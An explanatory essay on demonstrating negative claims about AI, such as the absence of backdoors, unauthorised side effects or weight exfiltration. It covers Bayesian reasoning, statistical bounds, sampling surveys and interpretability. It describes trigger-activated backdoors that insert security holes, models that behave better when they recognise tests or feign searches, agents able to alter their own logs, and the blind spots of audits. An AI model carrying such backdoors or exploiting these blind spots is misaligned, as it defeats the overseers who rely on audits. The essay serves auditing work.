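# How an AI system could demonstrate that something did not happen

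## What it takes to show that something did not happen

A negative claim says that some event did not occur or that some property is absent. People who build, buy and regulate AI routinely rely on such claims, for example that a model has no backdoor, that an agent changed nothing outside its task, or that no weights left a server last month. Anyone who wants to act on a negative claim has to ask what evidence could support it, since there is no object to point to and no event to replay.

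A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately put into a model and that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs except when a request contains a certain phrase, and then add a security hole. A side effect is a change to the world, or to a computer system, that the task did not call for. For example, an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) might fix a failing test as asked but also delete a colleague's files. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, so a thief who copies them has the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of weights, or any other data, out of a protected system.

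The overseer is the person or body that needs convincing, such as an engineer, a regulator, or a government checking up on another government. The prover is the party that offers the demonstration. This is often the developer, but it can also be the AI system itself. The overseer may have good reason to trust neither the developer nor the system.

### What the claim covers

It is logically possible to prove a negative, contrary to the popular saying. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and many everyday negatives can be reworded as positives. "No weights left the server" means the same as "everything that left the server was something other than weights", and an overseer with a full list of the outgoing traffic could check that item by item. The difficulty is that the list may be very long, and the overseer may not know whether it is complete.

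The server claim covers a bounded stretch of time. Stephens (2011) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that claims of absence usually need a limit of this kind; one of his examples is "no bear tracks within the past week". It helps that a month that has ended contains a fixed number of transfers, but if nobody recorded the traffic, there may be nothing left on the server to inspect later.

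Other claims concern a finished object, such as a file or a collection of training documents. An overseer can read all of it, and can read it again next year with better tools. The claim about the agent is partly of this kind, because engineers can compare the disk before and after the task. But this comparison may miss an email that the agent sent to another computer, or a file that it created and then deleted. "Outside its task" also needs an exact definition, which engineers call a specification, before anyone can check the claim, and few task descriptions list everything the agent may touch.

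The backdoor claim concerns the model's behaviour on every possible input, even though the weights are a finished object stored in a file. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences ten tokens long, and any of them could be the trigger. A tester who tried a million a second for a year would cover roughly 3 × 10^13. The overseer therefore cannot try every input and has to sample them or reason about the weights.

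### What an empty search is worth

If the overseer searches and finds nothing, that can be evidence that the event did not happen. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) describes someone who thinks the keys may be on the bookshelf, looks, and sees only books. That person can sensibly conclude that the keys are not there. The standard warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false as a general rule. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the line in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

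Econlib, an economics site, quotes a version of the proof by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk. A person's present confidence that a thing exists is a weighted average of the confidence they would have after finding a sign of it and the confidence they would have after failing to find one. If finding the sign would raise their confidence, failing to find it must lower it, or the average would not equal their present confidence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests calling this the "risk principle": an experiment that has a chance of confirming a hypothesis also has a chance of disconfirming it.

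How far confidence should fall depends on two quantities. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the thing is there. Let *d* be the detection power, the probability that the search would have found the thing if it were there. A search can come up empty in two ways. Either the thing is there and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − *p*. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that the thing is there after all:

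*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, *p* is 10%. A search with a detection power of 90% catches 90 of the 100 and misses 10. That leaves 910 models that look clean, and the chance that any one of them has a backdoor is about 1.1%. With a detection power of 50%, the search misses 50, which leaves 950 models that look clean, and the chance is about 5.3%. With a detection power of zero, the chance stays at 10%.

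The slogan holds in that last case. Stephens argues that if nobody has looked for a medicine's harmful effects, the lack of reports is not even a slight reason to think it harmless. Someone has to have searched in a way that could have found the effects if they existed.

The same arithmetic is simpler in odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* applies this to unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land, so he puts the chance that they would have found unicorns by now, if they existed, at 99%. The failure to find any therefore counts against unicorns by a factor of 100 to 1. An overseer who started at 10% would end near 0.1%, and a more suspicious one who started at 50% would end near 1%. They agree on what the search contributed even though their final probabilities differ, so a prover does better to report the detection power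 than a final probability, which depends on the reader's initial suspicion.

The formula holds only if a search never raises a false alarm, and real scans for backdoors sometimes do. If a search flags a fraction *f* of clean models, the 1 − *p* in the denominator becomes (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, *d* at 90% and *f* at 20%, a clean result leaves about a 1.4% chance of tampering, compared with 1.1% under the simple formula. The difference is small until *f* approaches *d*. When the two are equal, the search flags clean and tampered models at the same rate, so a clean result carries no information. For a sign to count as "genuine evidence" of something, Stephens requires it to be more probable if the thing is there than if it is not.

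Silence should not make an overseer more suspicious, though some people have argued that it should. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of any sabotage on the West Coast was the most ominous sign of all. "I believe we are just being lulled into a false sense of security," he said. Yudkowsky replies, in an essay on Read the Sequences, that a secret network of saboteurs might well hold back for a while, but quiet is even more likely if there is no network. In the terms above, cunning opponents lower *d*, at worst to zero, in which case the quiet leaves suspicion unchanged. Stephens gives the example of a friend staying at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. With that friend around, clean snow is no evidence of whether the bear visited.

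### The mesh of the net

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, analysed the slogan more fully in 2009. He used the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and favours it more strongly the larger the ratio of the two probabilities. His main case was the fossil record. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species supports the idea that they share an ancestor, failing to find one must count against it. But fossils form rarely and expeditions find few of them, so finding none is nearly as probable if the species share an ancestor as if they don't. If a dig had one chance in a thousand of turning up an intermediate form that did exist, an empty dig would lower a 10% probability that the form existed to 9.99%. Sober therefore read the slogan charitably, as a loose way of saying that absence of evidence is often very *weak* evidence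 of absence.

Strevens objects to this point, and his objection matters more to an overseer than the point itself. Finding a fossil establishes that the creature existed, whatever anyone thought the odds of finding it were. Scientists agree that a dig would find nothing if the creature never existed, but they disagree about how likely it would be to find nothing if the creature did exist, because that depends on where the creature lived, how well its bones were likely to survive and where the expedition dug. Strevens concludes that an empty dig gives each scientist some private reason to doubt that the creature existed but gives science as a whole no objective evidence. Researchers cannot tell whether the creature never lived or whether, as he puts it, "we have not looked nearly hard enough".

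A software vendor and a critic could disagree in the same way as the palaeontologists. The vendor has scanned a model for backdoors, found none, and puts the scan's detection power at 90%, while the critic puts it at 5%. If both start from the same 10% probability of a backdoor, the vendor arrives at 1.1% and the critic at about 9.5%, and the clean scan can't settle which of them is right. Strevens's standard may be too strict for someone who must decide soon whether to run the model, since even a disputed figure is better than none. But engineers can test a scan by planting backdoors of their own and counting how many it catches, which palaeontologists can't do with intermediate forms. Statisticians can also use a run of clean trials to calculate an upper limit on how often a failure occurs.

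Sober's other example comes from the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. In Eddington's version (included in a University of St Andrews collection of his sayings), a student of fish casts a net with a two-inch mesh, examines the catch, and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. He expects further catches to bear this out "however often he repeats it", and they do. Sober used a ten-inch mesh and compared the hypothesis that all the fish in a lake are longer than ten inches with the hypothesis that half of them are. The net brings up only long fish on either hypothesis, so the ratio is one and the catch favours neither. The absence of small fish from the catch is no evidence that the lake has none, because the net's detection power for small fish is zero, however good it may be for big ones.

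Searches of AI models also miss some kinds of things. A tester who writes thousands of prompts in ordinary English has a fair chance of hitting a trigger that is a common English phrase, but almost no chance of hitting a random string of symbols. Repeating the same search does little to fix this. Suppose a scan catches 90% of the backdoors of kinds it can detect, but 20% of possible backdoors are of kinds it cannot detect at all. One run then has a 72% chance of catching a backdoor. If each further run had an independent 72% chance, a few clean results would remove most of the suspicion. But because every run misses the same 20%, clean results after the second hardly reduce it further.

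| Clean runs | Chance of a backdoor if the runs are independent | Chance of a backdoor if every run has the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 2.2% |

The floor in the right-hand column comes entirely from backdoors that the scan cannot detect. Even a mediocre second method that misses different backdoors would lower the floor more than a hundred more runs of the scan would. A report of ten thousand clean tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the tests had in common.

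### Who has to prove it

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, a rule has to decide which side loses. Lawyers call this rule the burden of proof. After an inconclusive scan for backdoors, a model passes if a critic had to show that it has one, but fails if the developer had to show that it has none.

The burden of proof ordinarily lies with the accuser, partly because people believe negatives are hard to prove. American appellate judges often reason from the premise that "it is never easy to prove a negative", a habit that *The Negative Effect Fallacy* (2017) criticises. One source of the confusion is that "negative" can also mean a decrease, which is no harder to measure than an increase.

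Sometimes, though, the rules require a party to prove something it cannot. The old name for this is *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. Producing the devil would prove that he exists, but failing to produce him would not prove that he doesn't. In an example from patent law, the impossible task is to prove a positive. A company holds a patent on a way of making some product, and a rival starts selling an identical product. To win, the patent holder would have to show which process the rival uses inside its own factory.

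Lawmakers found two solutions to this problem: courts can let the patent holder obtain the rival's records, which lawyers call discovery, or they can reverse the burden of proof. Under Article 34 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, a court may order the defendant to prove that its process differs from the patented one (IPPT, *Article 34*). Member states must presume that the defendant copied, unless it proves otherwise, in at least one of two situations: where the product is new, or where copying is substantially likely and the patent holder could not determine the process used despite reasonable efforts. The defendant must then prove that it did not use the patented process. It can do so because it knows which process it did use and can show it.

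European product law now applies similar remedies to software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, Mondaq's *Defective by design* notes that a court will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and can also do so if technical complexity makes the claimant's case excessively difficult. DataGuidance reports that in AI cases, claimants should argue that this difficulty exists but need not prove it or explain the AI system's specific characteristics. Whether AI also needs its own liability rules is still disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October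 that lawmakers had split over bringing them back.

Of these remedies, disclosure helps an overseer more than a presumption does. A presumption settles who is liable, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the model has a backdoor. If the developer can't find out either, reversing the burden only shifts the devil's proof to the developer. The patent defendant was lucky to have a positive fact to show. Disclosure raises detection power. An investigator with the weights and the server logs can find things that an outsider typing prompts cannot.

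### What a demonstration needs

To establish more than a presumption that something did not happen, a prover must supply a bounded domain, a known probability of detecting the event if it occurred there, and a trustworthy way for the facts to reach the overseer. The domain may be a stated month, a particular file or a written list of inputs. The probability may be measured, or a mathematical argument may show that nothing in the domain could escape detection.

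Philosophers tend to assume the path by which evidence would reach an observer, so it is easy to overlook. Strevens sets aside two cases in which a fossil expedition's silence is plainly no evidence, because the expedition has not reported back yet or because its truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. Such cases may be the main worry for an overseer reading an AI agent's logs, since an empty log can mean that nothing happened, that the logging stopped, or that somebody removed the lines. The path can hold even when the prover is dishonest. Computer scientists have devised interactive proofs, in which an overseer's questions expose a cheating prover's false claim with high probability.

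The claim about the server has a clearly defined domain, but its path is weak because it depends entirely on logs that an intruder would want to alter. For the backdoor, the overseer can have the file itself and still have little idea what share of possible backdoors a scan would catch. The claim about the agent is the hardest of the three to establish, because the agent's task seldom has clear limits and the record of what it did is often stored on a machine it could write to.

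## The view that a well-measured search is enough

Several professions routinely conclude from a search that something is absent. Vets certify a country's cattle as free of a disease without testing every cow. Conservation agencies declare an invasive species eradicated, and surgeons tell patients that nobody has yet died of an operation. Careful professionals attach a residual bound to such a claim, which is an upper limit on how common the thing could still be, given that the search did not find it. Auditors of AI systems can work the same way. They argue that an overseer who accepts a residual bound for beef and surgery has no good reason to demand certainty about software.

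### The rule of three

The simplest residual bound comes from medicine. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule that the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. If *n* patients have had the operation and none has died, the risk of death could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

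The derivation is short. Let *p* be the probability of failure on each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for *n* above 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

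| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 minutes |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 35 days |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 95 years |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the system is below the limit, but that chance also depends on how suspicious the overseer was beforehand.

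Even with a limit of 0.1%, a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to a thousand times a day. The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only a fraction *d* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*), so 3,000 clean trials with a tester that catches half of all failures give the same limit as 1,500 with one that catches them all.

### Trials that resemble real use

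The derivation assumes the same failure rate, *p*, for every trial, and the result is useful only if *p* is also the failure rate in real use. So the trials have to be a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Three thousand rewordings of one question are not such a sample, and neither are 3,000 exam problems if customers mostly want help with email.

OpenAI has tried to meet this condition. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for misbehaviour. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur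 in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, this is roughly the upper limit that 100,000 conversations without such misbehaviour can support. The team's audit of real conversations after the release found no such misbehaviour.

This approach also avoids the problem that models can recognise ordinary tests. A detector model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more trials won't show how it behaves in real use.

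Even so, one forecast was off by a factor of 21. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they regard as fixable engineering faults. But an error of that size is much larger than the statistical uncertainty that the rule of three describes. The sample also left out business customers, programmers using the model through its API, and conversations with attached files, so a bound from it doesn't apply to them.

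### Surveys for freedom from disease

Vets must allow for tests that miss some infected animals and for a finite population, both of which the rule of three leaves out. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) write in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that the vets' subject "consists in quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Absolute proof would take a perfect test on every animal, and no perfect test exists.

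A vet therefore starts by choosing a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection the survey is meant to detect. Suppose it is 1%, and the blood test catches 80% of infected animals. At that prevalence, a randomly chosen animal has a 0.8% chance of testing positive. The chance that *n* animals all test negative is 0.992^*n*, which falls below 5% at 373 animals. A perfect test would require only 299. If all 373 test negative, the vet can report with 95% confidence that the disease, if present, affects less than 1% of the cattle.

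People usually shorten this to "free of disease". According to the guide to epiR, a software package for planning such surveys, a more correct label is the probability that prevalence is below the design level. The shorthand does little harm with a contagious disease, because an infection in a herd tends to spread until it passes 1%. A backdoor doesn't spread, so if one model in ten thousand has one, a survey designed for 1% will keep missing it.

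*More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, published by the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, gives a formula for small populations. For a herd of 1,000, with the same test and the same 1% threshold, the formula gives a sample of 323. If only one animal in the herd is infected, a vet with a perfect test would need to sample 950 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. With the 80% test, the formula gives 1,188, more animals than the herd contains, because even testing all of them once would find the infected one only 80% of the time.

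Many negative claims about AI resemble the single-animal case. If one of a server's 1,000 outgoing transfers contained the weights, an auditor who opened 300 of them at random would probably miss it. Sampling can show that something is rare, but to rule out a single event the auditor has to check nearly everything with a nearly perfect test.

False alarms are less of a worry. Vets usually follow up each positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out, and auditors can do the same with a suspicious transcript. Auditors can also define their terms in advance, as vets do. Meletis and colleagues list four things to settle before a survey begins: what counts as a case, which population the claim covers, the period it covers, and the design prevalence. An AI audit that settled all four would be easier to interpret than one that reported only the number of tests.

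### Estimating what the search missed

Audits more often find a few problems than none. After the developer fixes them, the overseer wants to know how many are left. Ecologists answer a similar question about fish with a method called capture-recapture. They net some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose two teams look for flaws in the same system. One finds 12, the other finds 10, and 8 flaws appear on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, so its detection power seems to be about two thirds. If its 10 flaws are two thirds of the total, the total is about 15. Between them the teams have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so about one flaw remains. Neither team needed to know its detection power beforehand, because the overlap is enough to estimate it.

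The calculation fails when both teams have the same blind spot. If the system has another 20 flaws of a kind that neither team knows how to look for, the two lists and their overlap stay the same, and so does the estimate of 15, but the true number is 35. A milder version of the problem arises when some flaws are easier to spot than others. Both teams find the easy ones, so the overlap grows and the estimate is too low.

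AI searchers appear to share blind spots. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can rediscover 95 known security flaws in software. In its main setting, ten models made four passes each and together found 84 of the flaws. If each pass had independently had even a one-in-five chance of catching each flaw, the forty passes would almost certainly have found all 95. Mixing models helped only slightly. One pass from each of the four leading models found an expected 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model.

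Human programmers also make correlated errors. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

A related method uses a single list and counts the kinds of failure that appeared exactly once. If one trial were removed from the record, it would show a kind of failure missing from the rest only if that kind had been seen once. The share of such trials therefore estimates the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind. If 20 kinds of failure appear exactly once in 1,000 trials, that chance is about 20/1,000, or 2%. The mathematician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, and it is named after him and Alan Turing. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) reports simulations in which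 the average estimate never fell below the true figure.

Developers tend to check such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when they like the result, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule that stays valid however often the developer checks. It works like a gambler betting that the chance of a new kind of failure has dropped below some threshold. The gambler wins a little money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses some whenever one appears. While the chance is still above the threshold, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty. The developer can therefore stop testing once the gambler has twenty dollars.

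The rule is reliable but requires many sessions. Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. A variant in which an AI judge labelled most of the sessions, with verified labels for the rest, cut the number of verified labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The guarantee also requires that every real failure has some chance of getting a verified label. Otherwise the shared blind spot would remain, because a failure that the judge never recognises would never be counted.

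### Failures too rare to test for

The best-known objection to this view is that the testing can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that flies aircraft. Designers wanted the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight to be about one in a billion, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take three times as much running time, with no failures.

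Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then considered shortcuts. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six real programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another was to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testing can't confirm that the failures are independent. In one of their examples, versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably run for a century without a joint failure. An engineer who took that century as proof of independence would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 300.

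Faster testing helps in some cases, because the time needed depends on how many inputs the program handles on a mission. Butler and Finelli found that a program taking one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing at ten inputs a second. AI developers can also run many more copies of a model than NASA could run of a flight computer, and a million copies would bring the 1.14 million years down to a little over one. But somebody has to supply a million streams of realistic input and judge all the answers, and the work at OpenAI showed that the inputs stop being realistic well before computing power runs out.

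The objection limits what testing can show but doesn't make it useless, and safety engineers have mostly accepted this view. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

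### Triggers that tests seldom meet

A newer objection concerns failures that are rare in testing but common in use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proved lower bounds on the error in a black-box auditor's assessment of such failures, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested where it seldom snows and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

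The theorem uses four quantities. The auditor runs *m* tests. A test input sets off the bad behaviour with probability at most *ε*, and an input in real use does so with probability at least *δ*, which is larger. *L* is the extra harm on such inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the auditor uses to estimate the risk in real use, the average error in the worst case is at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*

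When *mε* is no more than 1/6, this is at least 5*δL*/24.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers unless an input triggers the bad behaviour. The auditor therefore sees the same answers from both with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*m*, even though their true risks differ by at least *δL*. When the answers are the same, the auditor's estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks half the time, and it is then off by at least half the gap. Multiplying these two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

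Suppose the trigger appears in one test in a million but in 10% of real use, and does maximum harm. After 100,000 tests, nine auditors in ten will see no failures, and the rule of three will give them an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate. That limit is correct for the conditions they tested, but the failure rate in use is 10%. By Srivastava's formula, no analysis of the same tests could reduce the worst-case error in the estimated risk below about 2.3 percentage points.

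The theorem rests on strong assumptions: the tests are random, the auditor can't see the model's internals or its real use, and an unsafe model shows no sign of being unsafe until the trigger appears. The size of the guaranteed error also depends on the gap between *δ* and *ε*. If the trigger were as rare in use as in the tests, at one in a million, the guaranteed error would shrink to about 0.00002 percentage points, far below the limit the auditor had already reported. The result is therefore consistent with the rule of three, and it quantifies the error that can arise when the rule's main assumption fails.

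A second theorem covers auditors who choose each test based on earlier answers. Srivastava places the triggers at random among all possible inputs, so every input has the same chance *ε* of being a trigger and choosing tests adaptively doesn't help the auditor. The worst-case error is then at least (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), which is at least 7*εL*/32 when *mε* is no more than 1/8. However, this bound contains *ε* where the first had *δ*, because randomly placed triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing. The error it guarantees is therefore tiny for a one-in-a-million trigger.

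Srivastava presents both results as worst cases and doesn't suggest that ordinary trained models contain triggers like these. Whether somebody could build one on purpose is a separate question.

### How auditors reply

Auditors can answer the snow example by testing in the snow. If 1% of 3,000 clean test drives took place in snow, the limit on the overall failure rate is 0.1%, but the limit for snow rests on only 30 drives and is about 10%. Another 3,000 clean drives in snow would lower that limit to 0.1%, and the result would hold even for someone who drives only in snow. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. It protects the overseer against changes in how often each condition occurs, but only for conditions that someone thought to include.

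Averaging the limits from separate strata can make the overall limit too pessimistic. If each of ten conditions has 300 clean trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for each, so the average is also 1%. Pooled, the same 3,000 trials would support a limit of 0.1% if all ten conditions were equally common in use. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding of pessimism and proposes an alternative formula. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting the separate limits next to the overall one.

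It also makes sense to search where failures are most likely, as vets do when they sample high-risk herds. The tester then has to correct for the skew. If dangerous requests make up 1% of real use but half of the tests, each failure on a dangerous request counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. Li and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds after this correction, as long as the tester knows how far the tests depart from real use and the weights applied to the results have a fixed maximum.

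Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, went further and used a search that finds the dangerous region by itself. They were looking for prompts that make a model give very long replies. They sent 1,000 random prompts, kept the tenth that drew the longest replies, generated variations that drew replies at least as long, and repeated the process. Each round multiplies the probability by 0.1, so the method can reach rare events in a few rounds. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, it took 3,700 queries to estimate that about one prompt in 4,300 would draw a reply of 6,000 tokens or more. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply.

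Switching to a different source of random starting prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100, and Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs prompts that produce the behaviour to a lesser degree, to guide the search. Replies can be of any length, so a prompt that draws 2,000 tokens is a hint that a similar one may draw even more. A well-made backdoor gives no such hints, because the model behaves normally until the whole trigger is present. An auditor who could see inside the model might still find hints there.

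Auditors can also limit their claim to what the search supports. An auditor might report that a checker known to catch 90% of planted failures found none in 100,000 conversations drawn at random from last month's traffic, so the failure rate in such traffic is below one in 30,000 with 95% confidence. The 90% means little unless the planted failures resemble real ones. If they do, the claim is sound, and a company deciding whether to let a model answer customers' emails could reasonably act on it. The claim would not help the company against somebody who had planted a backdoor, because that person knows the trigger and can use it on the first try rather than drawing inputs at random.

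## The view that absence can be read from inside the model

An auditor who looks for a backdoor by typing test inputs has to guess the trigger, which whoever planted the backdoor already knows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, have hoped to remove that disadvantage. A model that reacts to a secret phrase must contain mechanisms for recognising the phrase and acting on it. These are in the weights whether or not anyone types the phrase, so an auditor who could read the weights would not need to guess.

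In principle, examining a model's internal parts takes far less work than testing every possible trigger. There are about 10^47 possible triggers ten tokens long, but a model has far fewer parts that could respond to one. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers. If an auditor could divide each layer into 16,000 meaningful parts, there would be 672,000 to examine. At one a minute, that would take about 15 months of nonstop reading, and AI agents could split the work. An inventory with nothing suspicious in it would be evidence about every input at once, which no number of test prompts can provide.

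### Splitting activity into features

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Neurons are the individual units that help compute these numbers, and each one responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. The simplest way to read a network is one neuron at a time, but as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, single neurons can mislead because many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron plays a part in many concepts.

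A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, and the *d*s are fixed directions, called features, which the autoencoder learns in training. Each *a* is the strength of one feature in this activation, and a feature is active when its *a* is not zero. Training reduces the distance between *x* and the sum while keeping nearly all the *a*s at zero. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B has about 16,000 features, of which about 60 are active on a typical token. A person or another AI model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "legal citations".

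Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decompose the network, describe the parts, and check the descriptions. An auditor who completed all three would have a labelled list of everything the model computes, and could search it for a part that recognises secret phrases.

### What a clean inventory requires

The list would have to be complete, and the way autoencoders learn makes that unlikely for backdoors in particular. An autoencoder learns from recordings of the model's activity on ordinary text, and learning a feature that is never active in those recordings does not improve its training score. Research at Anthropic in 2024 found that autoencoders were more likely to learn a feature for a city or chemical element the more often the text mentioned it. A trigger that never appears in the text may therefore get no feature at all. The recogniser for that trigger would still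 be in the weights, but the auditor's list would omit it because it was not active in the recordings.

Autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activity they are given. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They could predict about half of the error with a linear formula applied to the original activation. This half seemed to consist partly of features that the autoencoder had not learned yet, and it shrank as autoencoders grew. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the other half stayed roughly the same size even when autoencoders grew by orders of magnitude.

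Larger autoencoders did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so training a larger one partly repeats the same search with the same gaps. Larger autoencoders also tend to split one feature into several finer ones, and nobody has shown that this splitting ends in a final list of features.

The labels would also have to be right. A label summarises the passages where a feature was most active, so it can be accurate for nearly all of the feature's activity and still omit the rare case that matters.

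The last condition is that no combination of harmless parts can be dangerous, which is hard for a general-purpose model to meet. A model that can review code for security holes needs some representation of a security hole, and one that can discuss fraud needs some representation of deceit, so finding these features is not evidence of a backdoor. A connection between them and a trigger would matter, for example a path from "the request contains this phrase" to "insert a security hole". With 672,000 features, there are about 226 billion pairs to check, and a path may involve more than two features. Tracing connections back from the harmful features narrows the search, but only if the auditor knows which harms to start from.

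### Reading the neurons instead

In the autumn of 2026, the AI company Goodfire made a new case for optimism that doesn't rely on autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He says the neuron that responded to cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

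This approach has an advantage for negative claims because the network's designers fixed the list of neurons, so it is complete from the start. Cammarata's critics have not disputed this advantage. A recogniser for a phrase that nobody has typed must still use neurons on the list or the attention layers, which move information between tokens and need their own inventory.

A neuron's label can still leave out rare behavior. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. But they also describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode, in which it responds to tornadoes. Researchers can find that mode if the text they study mentions tornadoes, but they would miss a mode that responds only to a secret phrase the text doesn't contain.

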